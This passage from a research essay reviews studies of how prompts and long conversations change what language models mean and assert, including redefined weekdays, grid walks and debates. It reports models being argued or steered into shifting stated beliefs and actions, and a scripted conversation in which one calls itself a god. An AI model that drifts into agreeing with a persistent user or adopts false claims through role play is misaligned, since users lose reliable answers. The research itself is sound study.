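Earlier researchers called the generalizing behaviour non-Bayesian because it isn't the best strategy for the tasks in the training data. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is more useful to ask under which assumptions the behaviour is Bayesian. This is reasonable, but it brings back the difficulty with functions that are too easy to find. If we may choose the prior after seeing the behaviour, almost any behaviour counts as Bayesian. The claim that a model's weights contain a prior is informative only if we estimate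 the prior from some of the model's behaviour and use it to predict the rest, as both groups did.

For F_W, the difference between the two predictors matters more than their both being Bayesian. Weights that hold a short list of candidate meanings for "Monday" exclude almost every meaning, whereas weights that spread their prior over every possible mapping exclude almost none and set only the starting odds and how strongly evidence shifts them.

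### Prompts that build a rule

On a rival account, the model uses the examples in the prompt to construct a rule, which may not have been among any existing candidates. Models are usually trained by *gradient descent*, in which a program measures the error on some examples and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposed that a transformer's layers can perform equivalent steps on the examples in the prompt, while the weights stay the same.

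Suppose a prompt pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, and asks what goes with 5. A learner that assumes a rule of the form y = wx might start with w = 0. If the error is half the sum of the squared differences, one step of gradient descent changes w to

0.2 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 3

where 0.2 is the size of the step, chosen here to give exactly the right rule. The answer for 5 is then 15. We can also get this answer without calculating w, by multiplying each example's y by the product of its x and the new x:

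0.2 × (3×1×5 + 6×2×5) = 15

This is a sum over earlier items, each weighted by how it relates to the current one. The attention stage of a transformer computes sums of that kind, so a simplified attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent. On this account, the weights contain a procedure that can find "multiply by three", so they don't need to contain it as a candidate.

The clearest cases are small transformers trained on problems like this one, and *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) raises the question of whether the account extends to ordinary pretrained models. Dherin and colleagues proved that a prompt is equivalent to a change of weights, but this doesn't answer the question, since the equivalence holds whether or not the change reduces any error. Later work still uses the idea. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) suggests a version for classification,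 and Park, Lee and colleagues (ICLR 2025) interpret the way a prompt can rearrange a model's hidden states as a sign of such optimization. The two accounts may also be compatible. *Filtering Beats Fine-Tuning* (Kiruluta, 2026), a purely theoretical paper, derives gradient descent as a noiseless limiting case of Bayesian updating.

A *task vector* is a list of numbers that researchers extract from a model's hidden states while it processes examples of a task. Inserting the vector into a run without examples tends to make the model perform the task anyway, which can seem to support the idea that a prompt builds something. Research from 2023 suggested that one such vector could sum up a task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) qualifies this. It proposes that a task vector acts like a single example blended from the original ones, predicts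 that it will therefore fail on mappings that treat many independent features of the input differently, and confirms this in real language models. By this reasoning, one vector is unlikely to be enough to give each of a hundred words a new partner.

A task vector that works doesn't show that the prompt created the task, because the vector could be selecting a task that the weights already support. Bigelow and colleagues interpret adding a vector to the hidden states this way, as a shift in the starting odds. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that vectors from a larger model improved smaller models' classification accuracy by 6.4 per cent. So a small model's weights may support a task better than its own processing of the examples suggests.

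Gao and Gao (2026) give the most detailed evidence about the mechanism in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They studied three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using prompts that labelled sentences with invented words, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. They traced the answer to *attention heads*, the separate units that make up the attention stage. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy each sentence's class into the hidden state of the label that follows it. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety heads in later layers pick out the labels whose stored class matches that sentence and copy them into the answer. In one test, replacing an example's sentence with one of the opposite class changed the relative probability of the two labels by a factor of about eighteen, while replacing it with another sentence of the same class made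 almost no difference.

Selecting a meaning is hard to separate from building one here. Training probably didn't leave "foo" with a stored meaning of "pleasant experience", so the prompt must supply that pairing. But the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant, and the ability to attach a label to either, come from the weights. We could describe this as constructing a new meaning from old parts, or as choosing from an enormous set of possible pairings that the weights implicitly define. When Gao and Gao used words that already had a relevant meaning as labels, that meaning influenced the answer from outside the circuit that follows the examples.

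### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

If the examples in a prompt select a meaning, the number needed should depend on how probable that meaning was after training. If they build one, the number should depend mainly on how complicated the new mapping is. We could test this by comparing two equally simple redefinitions, one common in the training text and one rare. For example, "positive" and "negative" swap places in sarcasm and careless labelling, but hardly anyone swaps "soup" and "Tuesday". If examples select a meaning, the rare swap should need more of them, even when each example is equally clear. If they build one, the two swaps should need about the same number. The examples would need the same format in both cases, because Li and colleagues' results suggest that format affects how strongly examples influence the model.

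Another test uses an unfamiliar meaning. Suppose most people use "evening" for the time from five or six o'clock, but the examples in a prompt consistently start it at 3.40. A model that selects from a short list would settle on five o'clock however many examples it read, just as the memorizing predictor stayed at 0.90. A model with a continuous range of candidates would move towards 3.40, and so would one that builds a rule by gradient descent. The test can show that the weights exclude some meanings, but it can't distinguish a continuous prior from gradient descent.

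Showing that a meaning is impossible is harder, since a very small prior can look like zero. If each example favored a meaning four to one, a prior of one in a billion would be overcome after fifteen examples. If the evidence grew only with the square root of the number of examples, it would take 224. So a failure after eight examples shows little, and researchers would have to check whether the log odds rise at all over hundreds. If they stayed flat for one redefinition but rose for another that was equally complicated, the weights would probably be excluding the first meaning. If they stayed flat for every mapping of that complexity, the model might be unable to represent such mappings, as Dong and colleagues found for task vectors.

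## Experiments in which the prompt redefines familiar words

Counting the examples that a redefinition needs shows when a model's answers change, but not what happens to the pretrained meaning. The new role might replace it, or the two might coexist. Several groups of researchers have investigated this by giving models prompts in which familiar words have unfamiliar roles and examining the words' hidden states.

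### Everyday words on a grid

Park and colleagues placed sixteen common words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then listed the words visited by a random walk that moved to a neighbouring word at each step. They gave this list to Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and measured how much probability it assigned to the next word being a neighbour of the current one. The prompt contained only the list, so the model had to infer from it which words were neighbours.

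They then averaged each word's hidden states over the latest fifty words of the list to get one long vector per word. They plotted these vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they differ next most, and so on. These directions are the *principal components*, and the plot used the first two. With a long enough list, the sixteen words formed a slightly distorted four-by-four grid. In another test the list arranged the words in a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The hidden states for the two fruits were still close together at the sixth layer, but were on opposite sides by the twenty-sixth.

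Pictures of this kind can mislead, so the researchers also calculated the *Dirichlet energy*, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

E = Σ A_ij |h_i − h_j|²

Here h_i is the average hidden state of word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours in the prompt's arrangement and 0 otherwise. A low energy means that neighbours have similar hidden states. Suppose three words form a line, apple–sand–math, and their hidden states are the single numbers 0, 3 and 1. The energy is 3² + 2² = 13, counting each pair once. (The formula counts each pair twice, which doubles the figure.) If a longer list changes the hidden states to 0, 1 and 2, the energy falls to 1² + 1² = 2. The energy would also fall, to zero, if all three words had the same hidden state. To guard against that, researchers often divide it by the sum of the squared distances between all pairs, neighbours or not.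 This ratio falls from 13/14 to 2/6 in the example.

The energy fell as the list grew and reached its lowest point shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. The same happened in four other models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. To test whether the arrangement affects the predictions, Park and colleagues moved the current word's hidden state to another word's position along the first few principal components. On the ring, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word in 61 per cent of cases when they changed two components and 77 per cent when they changed three, compared with 20 per cent when they changed nothing. They describe this as a strong but incomplete causal link.

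### Whether the model is only copying

A model could make good predictions here without any grid. Researchers have found attention heads, called *induction heads*, that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If the list contains "car, bird" and "car" comes up again, such a head makes "bird" more likely.

Park and colleagues calculated how accurate a model would be if it could copy a word's neighbours after seeing the word once, or after seeing it twice. By their formula, a model that needs one sighting would reach 87 per cent accuracy after a hundred words on a ring of fifty. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then quickly, matching neither calculation. This rules out copying after one or two sightings, but not copying that needs several. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, report that Andy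 Arditi has since identified induction heads in the same Llama model and argued that they fully explain the rise in accuracy.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues tested that claim with lists that mixed walks on a grid and walks on a ring, using the same sixteen words for both. When each supplied half of the list, the hidden states showed the grid in some directions and the ring in others at right angles to them. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend. They also moved the last word's hidden state from a run on a grid walk into a run on a ring walk. In late layers this switched the model's preference almost completely to the word's neighbours on the grid. But a late hidden state already contains most of the model's prediction, so moving it would move the prediction even if induction heads had produced it. In a better test, they added a single "grid minus ring" direction to the hidden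 states in new lists. This recovered about 45 per cent of the difference between the two preferences, while random directions did almost nothing. They conclude that the model both copies and represents the whole arrangement. This fits badly with one of their results, in which the normalized energy for the ring rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the list grew, when it should have fallen.

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, provide better evidence against pure copying. They gave Gemma-2-27B a list of words generated by a walk on a hidden grid of sixteen positions. Each position stood for four related words, such as four animals or four foods, and one of the four was chosen at random at each step. They kept certain pairs of words from neighbouring positions from ever following each other in the list, then tested the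 model on those pairs. The model still scored the withheld neighbours above words from positions that were not neighbours, which it could not have done by only copying pairs of words. However, the four words at each position belonged to a familiar category, so the model could use their pretrained meanings to carry over a pattern from one animal to another.

### Scrambled weekdays

The sixteen words on the grid were largely unrelated before the prompt arranged them, but weekdays already have a strong order. Earlier research had shown that models' hidden states for the seven days lie on a circle in that order. Park and colleagues arranged the days in a new ring, where no day sat beside either of its usual neighbours, and gave Llama a list of randomly chosen pairs of neighbours from that ring.

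The first two principal components still showed the ordinary arrangement of the week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. So the hidden states contained both arrangements, and the ordinary one accounted for more of the differences between the days. The energy for the new ring fell only in the third and fourth components.

After a few pairs, the model still predicted the ordinary neighbours. That tendency soon weakened, and with enough pairs the model mostly predicted neighbours on the new ring. The new arrangement could therefore guide the predictions without dominating the hidden states.

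It is also doubtful that pairs like these redefine anything. If an office rota paired Monday with Thursday, nobody would conclude that "Monday" now named a different day. A model that learned the pairs but kept the ordinary order of the week would have interpreted such a rota correctly.

### A stated rule for the weekdays

In *Context Is King*, a preprint from the security company Zenity, David and Fomin (2026) redefined the calendar in the prompt. They listed the seven days in a scrambled order, with the first day following the last, and stated that the normal order did not apply. They gave no examples before asking a question such as what comes two steps after Monday.

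They read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, at a layer three-quarters of the way through the network. For each day they averaged this state over thirty-six questions, then subtracted the average for all seven days, leaving only the differences between days.

Their similarity score compares these differences with distances on a ring. For each of the twenty-one pairs of days, they calculated the distance between the two hidden states from the angle between them, and counted the steps between the two days on the ring, going the shorter way round. On the ordinary calendar, for example, Monday is one step from Tuesday and three from Friday. They then ranked the pairs by each distance. The score is the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

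Each set of hidden states is scored against both the imposed order and the ordinary order. In Gemma-31B, a later and larger model, the average scores over ten scrambled orders were +0.87 for the imposed order and −0.03 for the ordinary one. Months and clock hours gave similar results. When the prompt gave the ordinary order instead, the scores swapped, so the hidden states had moved.

When the prompt only mentioned a day or included it in a short story, the imposed order still scored higher than the ordinary one, but its lead fell from 0.90 to 0.52 for a mention and 0.46 for a story. Some of the original lead probably came from the model preparing to answer a question about order.

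**A tree instead of a ring.** David and Fomin also told the models that the days of the week formed a family tree, with one day at the top, two below it and four below those. The ring disappeared from the hidden states, and days on the same level of the tree moved closer together. The score for level was +0.67 in Gemma-31B and +0.68 in Alibaba's Qwen-27B. A prompt can therefore do more than relabel the points of a stored circle.

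The hidden states did not form a tree as we would draw one, because parents and their children were the furthest apart. The grouping by level may also have a simple explanation. In a list of statements about parents, the top day occurs only as a parent, the middle two as both parents and children, and the bottom four only as children, so a model could group the days by these roles without working out the tree. This explanation is weaker for the larger trees, which the researchers built from up to thirty-one unrelated nouns, because three middle levels contain words that are both parents and children. The score for the largest trees was still +0.73 in Gemma-31B.

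**Swapping one day for another.** To test whether the model uses the new order, David and Fomin replaced the hidden state of the day in the question with that of another day. Suppose the imposed order begins "Wednesday, Monday" and the question is what comes after Friday. When they replaced the hidden state for "Friday" with the one for "Wednesday", Gemma-31B answered "Monday", whereas the same swap in a prompt with the ordinary calendar made it answer "Thursday". They tried all forty-two ordered pairs of days with two scrambled orders, and the model always answered with the day that comes after the swapped-in day in the prompt's calendar.

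This shows that the model finds the answer by combining the identity of the day with the order in the prompt, but not that it uses the ring in its hidden states to do so. A model that looked up "Wednesday" in the list and read off the next item would give the same answers. David and Fomin acknowledge that they did not identify which direction in the hidden states matters.

**Smaller models.** The effect depends heavily on the model, as the average weekday scores show. The number in each model's name is roughly its size in billions of parameters.

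| Model | Score for imposed order | Score for ordinary order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | +0.87 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-12B | +0.81 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-E4B | +0.72 | +0.06 |
| Gemma-E2B | +0.60 | −0.06 |
| Qwen-27B | +0.67 | −0.01 |
| Qwen-9B | +0.10 | +0.44 |
| Qwen-4B | +0.31 | +0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.08 for the imposed order. David and Fomin say that the score rises with size within each family, but for weekdays Qwen-9B scored lower than Qwen-4B, and the smallest Gemma scored higher than either, so size is not the only factor. The swap also worked less well in small models. In Gemma-E2B it succeeded in 90 per cent of cases with the imposed order but in none with the ordinary one.

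The models' answers varied too. Gemma-12B, Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B always named the right next day under the imposed order, while weaker models fell back on the ordinary week. Even Gemma-31B did poorly on questions that needed several steps when it answered immediately. Across questions of one to six steps, it got 57 per cent right with immediate answers and all of them right with step-by-step reasoning. The same prompt therefore gives "Monday" a new role in one model and leaves the old one largely in place in another, so the weights make a difference here, however determinate their contribution turns out to be.

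### Why the two weekday experiments disagree

Park and colleagues found that the ordinary week dominated the hidden states, whereas David and Fomin found almost no trace of it. David and Fomin point to two differences in design, and their own data confirm that one of them matters. Park and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the weekday words, while David and Fomin read a single state at the end of the prompt. When David and Fomin followed the scores in Gemma-31B from the day's name to the end of the sentence, the name still had the ordinary order, and the imposed order replaced it only later. If they had read only the day's name, they would have found the ordinary week too.

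This makes sense if the model leaves the pretrained meaning of "Monday" in place and works out the new role when it produces an answer. The token "Monday" came after the rule in the prompt, so its hidden state could have reflected the new order, but apparently it did not. The model's next words depend most directly on the end of the sentence, where the new meaning overrides the pretrained one.

The other difference is that David and Fomin stated a rule, whereas Park and colleagues gave only examples. A list of pairs is compatible with both the ordinary calendar and the office rota, but a rule that cancels the normal order excludes the ordinary calendar. A Bayesian learner would also respond differently to the two prompts, since one explicit statement can be stronger evidence for a meaning than many ambiguous pairs.

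The experiments differ in other ways, so it is hard to tell how much each difference contributed to the results. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the study by Park and colleagues, is one of the models that failed with the stated rule. The measures also differ. Principal components rank arrangements by how much of the variation they explain, whereas the similarity score uses the whole hidden state and does not measure a weaker arrangement separately. Testing both kinds of prompt on one model, and applying both measures to both kinds of state, would show how much each difference matters.

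### Arrangements that a model forms but does not use

In practice, a redefinition usually appears in a system prompt or a user's message, and the model has to apply it in its own reply. The models that read random walks, by contrast, applied the new arrangement immediately, by continuing the list. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters, using four open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters and words arranged on grids and lines.

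In the *prefilled* condition, the walk was part of the model's own reply, and the model had to continue it. In the *user-message* condition, the walk was in a message from the user, with an instruction to predict the next word. The models usually gave a correct next word in the prefilled condition but struggled in the user-message condition, even with walks of 1,500 words. Their hidden states matched the grid about equally well in both conditions, if anything slightly better in the user-message condition.

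Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* for a given prompt if researchers can find it in the hidden states but it does not affect the reply, and *deployable* if it does affect the reply. By this standard, the arrangement the models had learned from the walk was largely inert in the user-message condition.

Their harder test, the *adaptive world modelling* task, required the models to use the grid for a new task. After the walk, the prompt gave about ten pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "move two places down the grid". The model had to apply the rule to a new word. It could not copy the answer from the walk, because words two places apart never follow each other there.

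The open models did badly, scoring at best about 40 per cent on a grid of sixteen words. For the rule "move one place down", that is only a little better than guessing one of the word's neighbours, which would score about 33 per cent. For the rule "move two places down", it is well above the 6 per cent or so expected from choosing among the sixteen words at random, so the arrangement helped at least a little.

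The difficulty of the rule explains only part of the failure. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates directly, some models scored above 75 per cent on the smaller grid. The researchers also found that the words' hidden states matched the grid less well in the example pairs than in the walk, so the arrangement had faded by the time the model had to use it.

Lepori and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Some did fairly well on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt gave the coordinates. Without coordinates, they could usually say that the words came from a grid of the right size, though the grading was lenient and did not check where they put each word. Hints about the size of the grid raised the models' accuracy on the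 task, but not to 100 per cent. On the simpler task of predicting the next word from a user's message, all but Gemini 2.5 Flash did well. Flash sometimes improved a great deal when the researchers switched off its reasoning.

These results agree with David and Fomin's on one point, that capable models use an arrangement much better when the prompt states it outright than when they have to infer it from a long list. A firm that writes "'Monday' means Wednesday" in its system prompt can therefore expect the model to follow its usage more reliably than a firm that relies on the model to pick up its slang from old emails.

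### Tests on later models

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 were among the strongest models when that study took place, and newer models may do better. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) repeated the rule task on nine models from seven families, including Qwen3 and Gemma 4. They also added up to thirty-two worked demonstrations before the question, each with its own walk, example pairs and correct answer. The words were names of fruit, and each demonstration put the fruits in different places.

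With more demonstrations, accuracy rose and then levelled off in all three Qwen3 models examined most closely, on all five arrangements. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar without success, but they used only three demonstrations and kept every word in the same place each time.

The demonstrations did not improve the arrangement. A *probe*, a simple program trained to tell from two words' hidden states whether the words are neighbours, was about as accurate with thirty-two demonstrations as with none, and the normalized Dirichlet energy of the walk hardly changed. But the arrangement moved to different directions in the hidden states, so a probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them. Compared with erasing random directions, erasing the arrangement also hurt the predictions more when there were demonstrations. The words in the example pairs, where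 Lepori and colleagues had found the grid fading, also came to match it more closely.

The demonstrations seem to have taught the models to use an arrangement they already had. Matsutani and colleagues warn that this explains only part of the gain, since some of it came from shortcuts such as ruling out certain answers. They also scored each model only on its choice among the words in the arrangement. The result still matters for describing the function F_W, because two input texts can give a word exactly the same place among other words but differ in whether the model can use that place.

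### What geometry can show about content

A prompt may affect a model even when the model's hidden states show no new arrangement. Hosseini and colleagues measured the angle between successive steps in the path of the hidden states from token to token. On grid walks, the path became straighter as the list grew, and the average straightness at each length correlated at 0.99 with the scores the model gave to correct neighbours. On question-and-answer examples, such as countries and their capitals, the path through the answer became no straighter as the examples accumulated, even though the researchers counted only runs that ended in a correct answer. On riddles, it became less straight. They tested only Gemma 2 models, and because they did not intervene on the hidden states, the correlation does not show that straightness helps. Still, a single geometric measure may miss some redefinitions.

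When a new arrangement appears, and changing it changes the model's answers, that is evidence about how the model relates words to one another. Park and colleagues connect their work with conceptual role semantics for this reason, and on Block's view such relations are part of narrow meaning. But the relations among seven words are only a small part of each word's role.

Suppose the firm whose staff call Wednesday "Monday" shifted all seven names by two days, so that "Tuesday" meant Thursday and "Sunday" meant Tuesday. Each pair of names would still be as many steps apart as before, so the similarity score for the ordinary order would stay high even if the model had adopted the new names perfectly. The same would be true if the firm reversed the order of the names. David and Fomin point out that a ring of seven has fourteen arrangements with identical distances, but only as a statistical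 caveat about their smallest sets of words.

Such measurements also couldn't reveal what the words refer to, since they would give the same result for the models trained on Earth and Twin Earth. Within one model, researchers could still detect the firm's new names by including words other than the names of days, such as "weekend". On the firm's calendar "Saturday" means Monday, so a model that had adopted the new names should no longer treat "Saturday" as part of the weekend.

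## Changes of meaning and changes of belief over a conversation

The firm that calls Wednesday "Monday" tells its model about the new meaning, but a long conversation can change what a model says without anyone redefining a word. Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot whether an overdraft is a loan, and it says no. The customer argues the point for twenty messages and asks again, and the chatbot says yes. It may now be using "loan" for any money that somebody owes. Or it may mean the same thing by "loan" as before but have accepted something new about overdrafts, such as that the bank charges interest on them and can demand repayment.

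F_W takes a sentence, together with the input text and the setting, to a content. If the twenty messages gave "loan" a wider sense, they changed the content of "An overdraft is a loan", and the change shows up in F_W. If they persuaded the model of something about overdrafts, the sentence has the same content as before, and the model has gone from denying it to asserting it. The weights help to determine that as well, but it concerns which sentences the model writes, not what they mean. (A model's "belief" here is whatever leads it to assert a sentence and act accordingly. Whether that deserves the name is another matter.)

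### Why the line is hard to draw

The American philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that there is a sharp line between changes of meaning and changes of belief. In his 1951 essay "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", he attacked the distinction between sentences that are true by virtue of meaning alone, such as "No bachelor is married", and sentences whose truth also depends on the facts. He argued that attempts to explain the distinction rely on notions such as synonymy, which need explaining just as much. He also held that we test our beliefs against experience as a group, so we can keep any sentence, whatever we observe, if we change enough of the others, and we can give up any sentence too. So when someone stops saying that overdrafts are not loans, the sentence itself does not show whether they have revised a definition or a factual belief.

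The difficulty is worse for *meaning holism*, the view that a word's meaning is its whole role in reasoning. Any difference of opinion then becomes a difference of meaning, as in Block's collateral information problem, so when the model starts to infer "loan" from "overdraft", both words change their meanings. The standard objection, which Fodor pressed, is that this makes changing one's mind impossible. The model's "no" and later "yes" would not contradict each other, because "loan" would mean something different each time, and neither would the claims of two people who argued about overdrafts.

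Block's proposal to speak of degrees of similarity weakens this result, since "loan" would keep nearly the same meaning. If the linguistic community settles what words refer to, and "loan" refers to the same arrangements throughout the conversation, then at least one of the model's answers is false and its belief has changed. On that view, a change in what a model says is a change of belief unless the input text or the setting establishes a new usage. This seems a sensible default. Quine himself allowed one clear case of truth by definition, an abbreviation that someone introduces explicitly, and the firm's rule about "Monday" is close to that.

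### Tests for telling them apart

Even without a sharp line between them, changes of meaning and changes of belief usually have different consequences, so we can ask the model further questions in the same conversation to help tell them apart.

| After the model has said "Yes, an overdraft is a loan" | If "loan" has a new meaning | If the model has a new belief about overdrafts |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what banks ordinarily mean by "loan" | It gives the old usage and says that overdrafts fall outside it | It gives the old usage and says that overdrafts fit it |
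| Ask about overdrafts without using the word "loan" | Its answers are the same as before | Some of its answers change |
| Ask whether an unpaid electricity bill is a loan | Its answer may change to "yes" | Its answer is still "no" |
| Show it a legal ruling that overdrafts are not loans | It can keep its new usage and note that the court uses the word differently | It has a reason to change its mind |

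Some cases will give mixed results. When a doctor tells Burge's patient that arthritis affects only the joints, the patient learns something about both the word and his thigh. The model may also have changed neither its meanings nor its beliefs, if it is only playing along with the customer. In that case, the change in its replies should reverse when its role changes, for example if the bank asks it to check those replies for mistakes.

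### Answers that change after a debate

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 about its beliefs before and after ten rounds of discussion. The model chose a different answer afterwards on 54.7 per cent of the questions.

The questions were moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe to answer. In one dilemma, a city has to decide whether to let street artists perform when they have a permit to assemble but lack the separate permits for amplified sound and projected images. The model read a supporting and an opposing statement and had to choose one without hedging. It then debated the case with a model from another family and chose again. Geng and colleagues picked cases on which the two models initially disagreed, so the result applies to contested questions and not to GPT-5's opinions in general.

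They also asked for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. After the debates, GPT-5 had moved an average of 29.2 points away from its starting side. The two measures can give different results, since a move from 45 to 55 would probably change a forced choice, whereas a move from 95 to 55 would not.

Grok 4's 27.2 per cent comes from 51 survey questions on political issues such as gun control and abortion. Between the two rounds of questions, the model read and summarised up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing. When it did its own research on the web instead, 10.8 per cent of its answers changed. Some changes may be chance, because a model doesn't always answer the same question in the same way. But GPT-5 changed only 1.7 per cent of its political answers after doing research, so chance probably explains little of the change on those questions. The options in the moral dilemmas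 were more evenly balanced, so chance may matter more there.

Geng and colleagues did not ask the models what "permit" or "gun control" ordinarily means, so they did not test whether the models kept the old usage. But they did examine behaviour, either by describing a situation and asking for a decision or by giving the model tools, such as a border officer's controls for approving and denying entry. A second model judged which side the action favoured. GPT-5's decisions switched sides in 40.6 per cent of cases after a debate, and Grok 4's in 23.3 per cent after reading. A new sense of "gun control" alone would not explain a change in what a model does. They add that stated beliefs and behaviour often changed by different amounts, and that neither necessarily matches what a model represents internally.

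One of their checks suggests that the models were not doing ordinary learning from evidence either. The researchers removed up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey topic from what Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 read, and the shifts did not consistently shrink. If the models had been weighing arguments about gun control, removing those arguments should have made a difference. The general tone of the reading seems to have mattered more, as it would if the models were continuing in the manner of the text. Whichever explanation is right, these results concern what the models assert and give no reason to think that F_W assigns new contents to the survey sentences.

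### When "factual" answers stop looking factual

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (January 2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 yes-or-no questions about basic science, each followed by "Yes" in one run and by "No" in another. They recorded the hidden state at the answer and fitted a formula that separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The formula in effect picks out one direction in the hidden states, and an answer's position along that direction is its "factuality" score. The *margin* is the correct answer's score minus the incorrect answer's, summed over all the questions. A positive margin means that the correct answers still score higher overall, and a negative one means that the incorrect answers do.

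They began with a game in which a user tells the model that it is opposite day and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer, followed by two examples. The margin became negative, so the direction had been tracking which answer suited the context. The researchers then fitted a new direction on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, to find one that the game could not reverse.

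They tested this direction on longer conversations, including a published one in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness and a scripted one in which a chatbot praises the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin stayed about the same for general science questions but became negative for questions on the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, and the researchers counted "no" as the factual answer.

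| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What the model is | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

Opposite day changed the model's answers to nearly everything, as we would expect if "yes" and "no" had exchanged meanings. Anyone who knows the game can work out the truth from the replies, so it is reasonable to say that "yes" expresses denial while the game lasts, and that F_W gives it a different content. The other two conversations barely changed the model's answers about general facts, so "yes" had kept its meaning. "Chakra" may still have acquired a new one. Asking about the same supposed powers in different words would help to settle this, but the simplest explanation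 is that the model now affirmed claims it had previously denied.

Lampinen and colleagues caution against calling even this a change of belief, and think their results fit a model playing a role. In one scripted argument, two copies of a model took opposite sides on whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as the model processed each side's turns. It would be very odd for a thinker to change its mind, or what it meant by "conscious", at every turn. In the chakras conversation, the researchers added one exchange in which a user says that the model has been undergoing evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin moved much of the way back but did not become positive. Stories had less effect than conversations, and the margin hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun.

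Replaying a conversation that another model had written had much the same effect on Gemma as holding a similar conversation with it. This also suggests that Gemma was playing a role, because it had not reached the replayed claims through its own reasoning.

Role play can still affect content, as it did with the newspaper seller's "today". "I am a god" is a false claim if a user asks in earnest, but not if everyone is pretending, and the factuality direction cannot separate the two cases.

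The researchers acknowledge that they used few conversations and that, because they read the hidden states after the answer was already in place, they could not check whether the factuality direction influences answers. In a separate experiment, they pushed the hidden states before the answer along a direction that normally makes "yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the push made "no" more likely. A direction that researchers identify in short prompts may therefore indicate something different later in a conversation. This complicates reading F_W off the hidden states, since the input text can change what a direction indicates as well as where a word lies along it.

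### How firmly a model holds a new answer

Suppose two customers have each got the model to say that overdrafts are loans. A single further message could change the model's answer in one conversation, while in the other the answer might stay the same after ten. Comparing answers before and after, as Geng and colleagues do, would count the two cases alike. The coin-toss tests by Li and colleagues capture the difference. They distinguish a belief's content, which is what the model predicts now, from its *weight*, which is the number of tosses that the prediction reflects.

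To measure the weight, they give a model some information about a coin, add m new tosses and see what the final estimate depends on:

estimate = c + aπ + Sκ

Here π is the proportion of heads that the original information conveyed, κ is the proportion in the new tosses, and c is a constant. The number a measures how much of the old belief is left, and S measures how far the new tosses move the estimate. The weight is then

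w = m × a/S

For an ideal reasoner who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the weight w is 16 × 64/16 = 64, the number of tosses behind the old belief. If new tosses make no difference, S is zero and w is infinite.

This gives the last test in the table above a numerical form. A stipulation should have infinite weight, because observations cannot refute it, while a report from a fallible source should have finite weight. Li and colleagues compared telling models to assume a certain probability of heads with giving them a report of that probability from a source of stated reliability. Asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, no model revised the probability it had been told to assume. Llama-3.1-8B did not revise the reported probability either, but the other five models did, giving it a weight of between 11 and 288 tosses. Asked instead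 for the probability that the next toss would be heads, all six revised the reported probability, and four also revised the one they had been told to assume.

Whether a model treats a sentence as fixed or as open to correction depends partly on which of two questions it is asked next, even when both should have the same answer. This would not have surprised Quine. The task involved only coins, and an assumed probability is not a definition of a word, so the result bears on F_W only indirectly. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model will treat a line as a definition just because it is phrased as one.

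A belief can also lack weight altogether. In two models with 8 billion parameters, the researchers changed the hidden states so that the model gave the answer it would have given after a different record of tosses. Sixteen new tosses removed most of the change, but a passage of the same length about a town library left it in place. In a newer model with 27 billion parameters, the change survived new tosses about as well as a belief based on a real record.

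### Stored facts against supplied facts

A single retrieved document can immediately create a conflict between what a model learned in training and what its input text says. Augenstein (2026) points out in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that models often ignore supplied text that contradicts what they have stored. The question is what determines which source a model follows.

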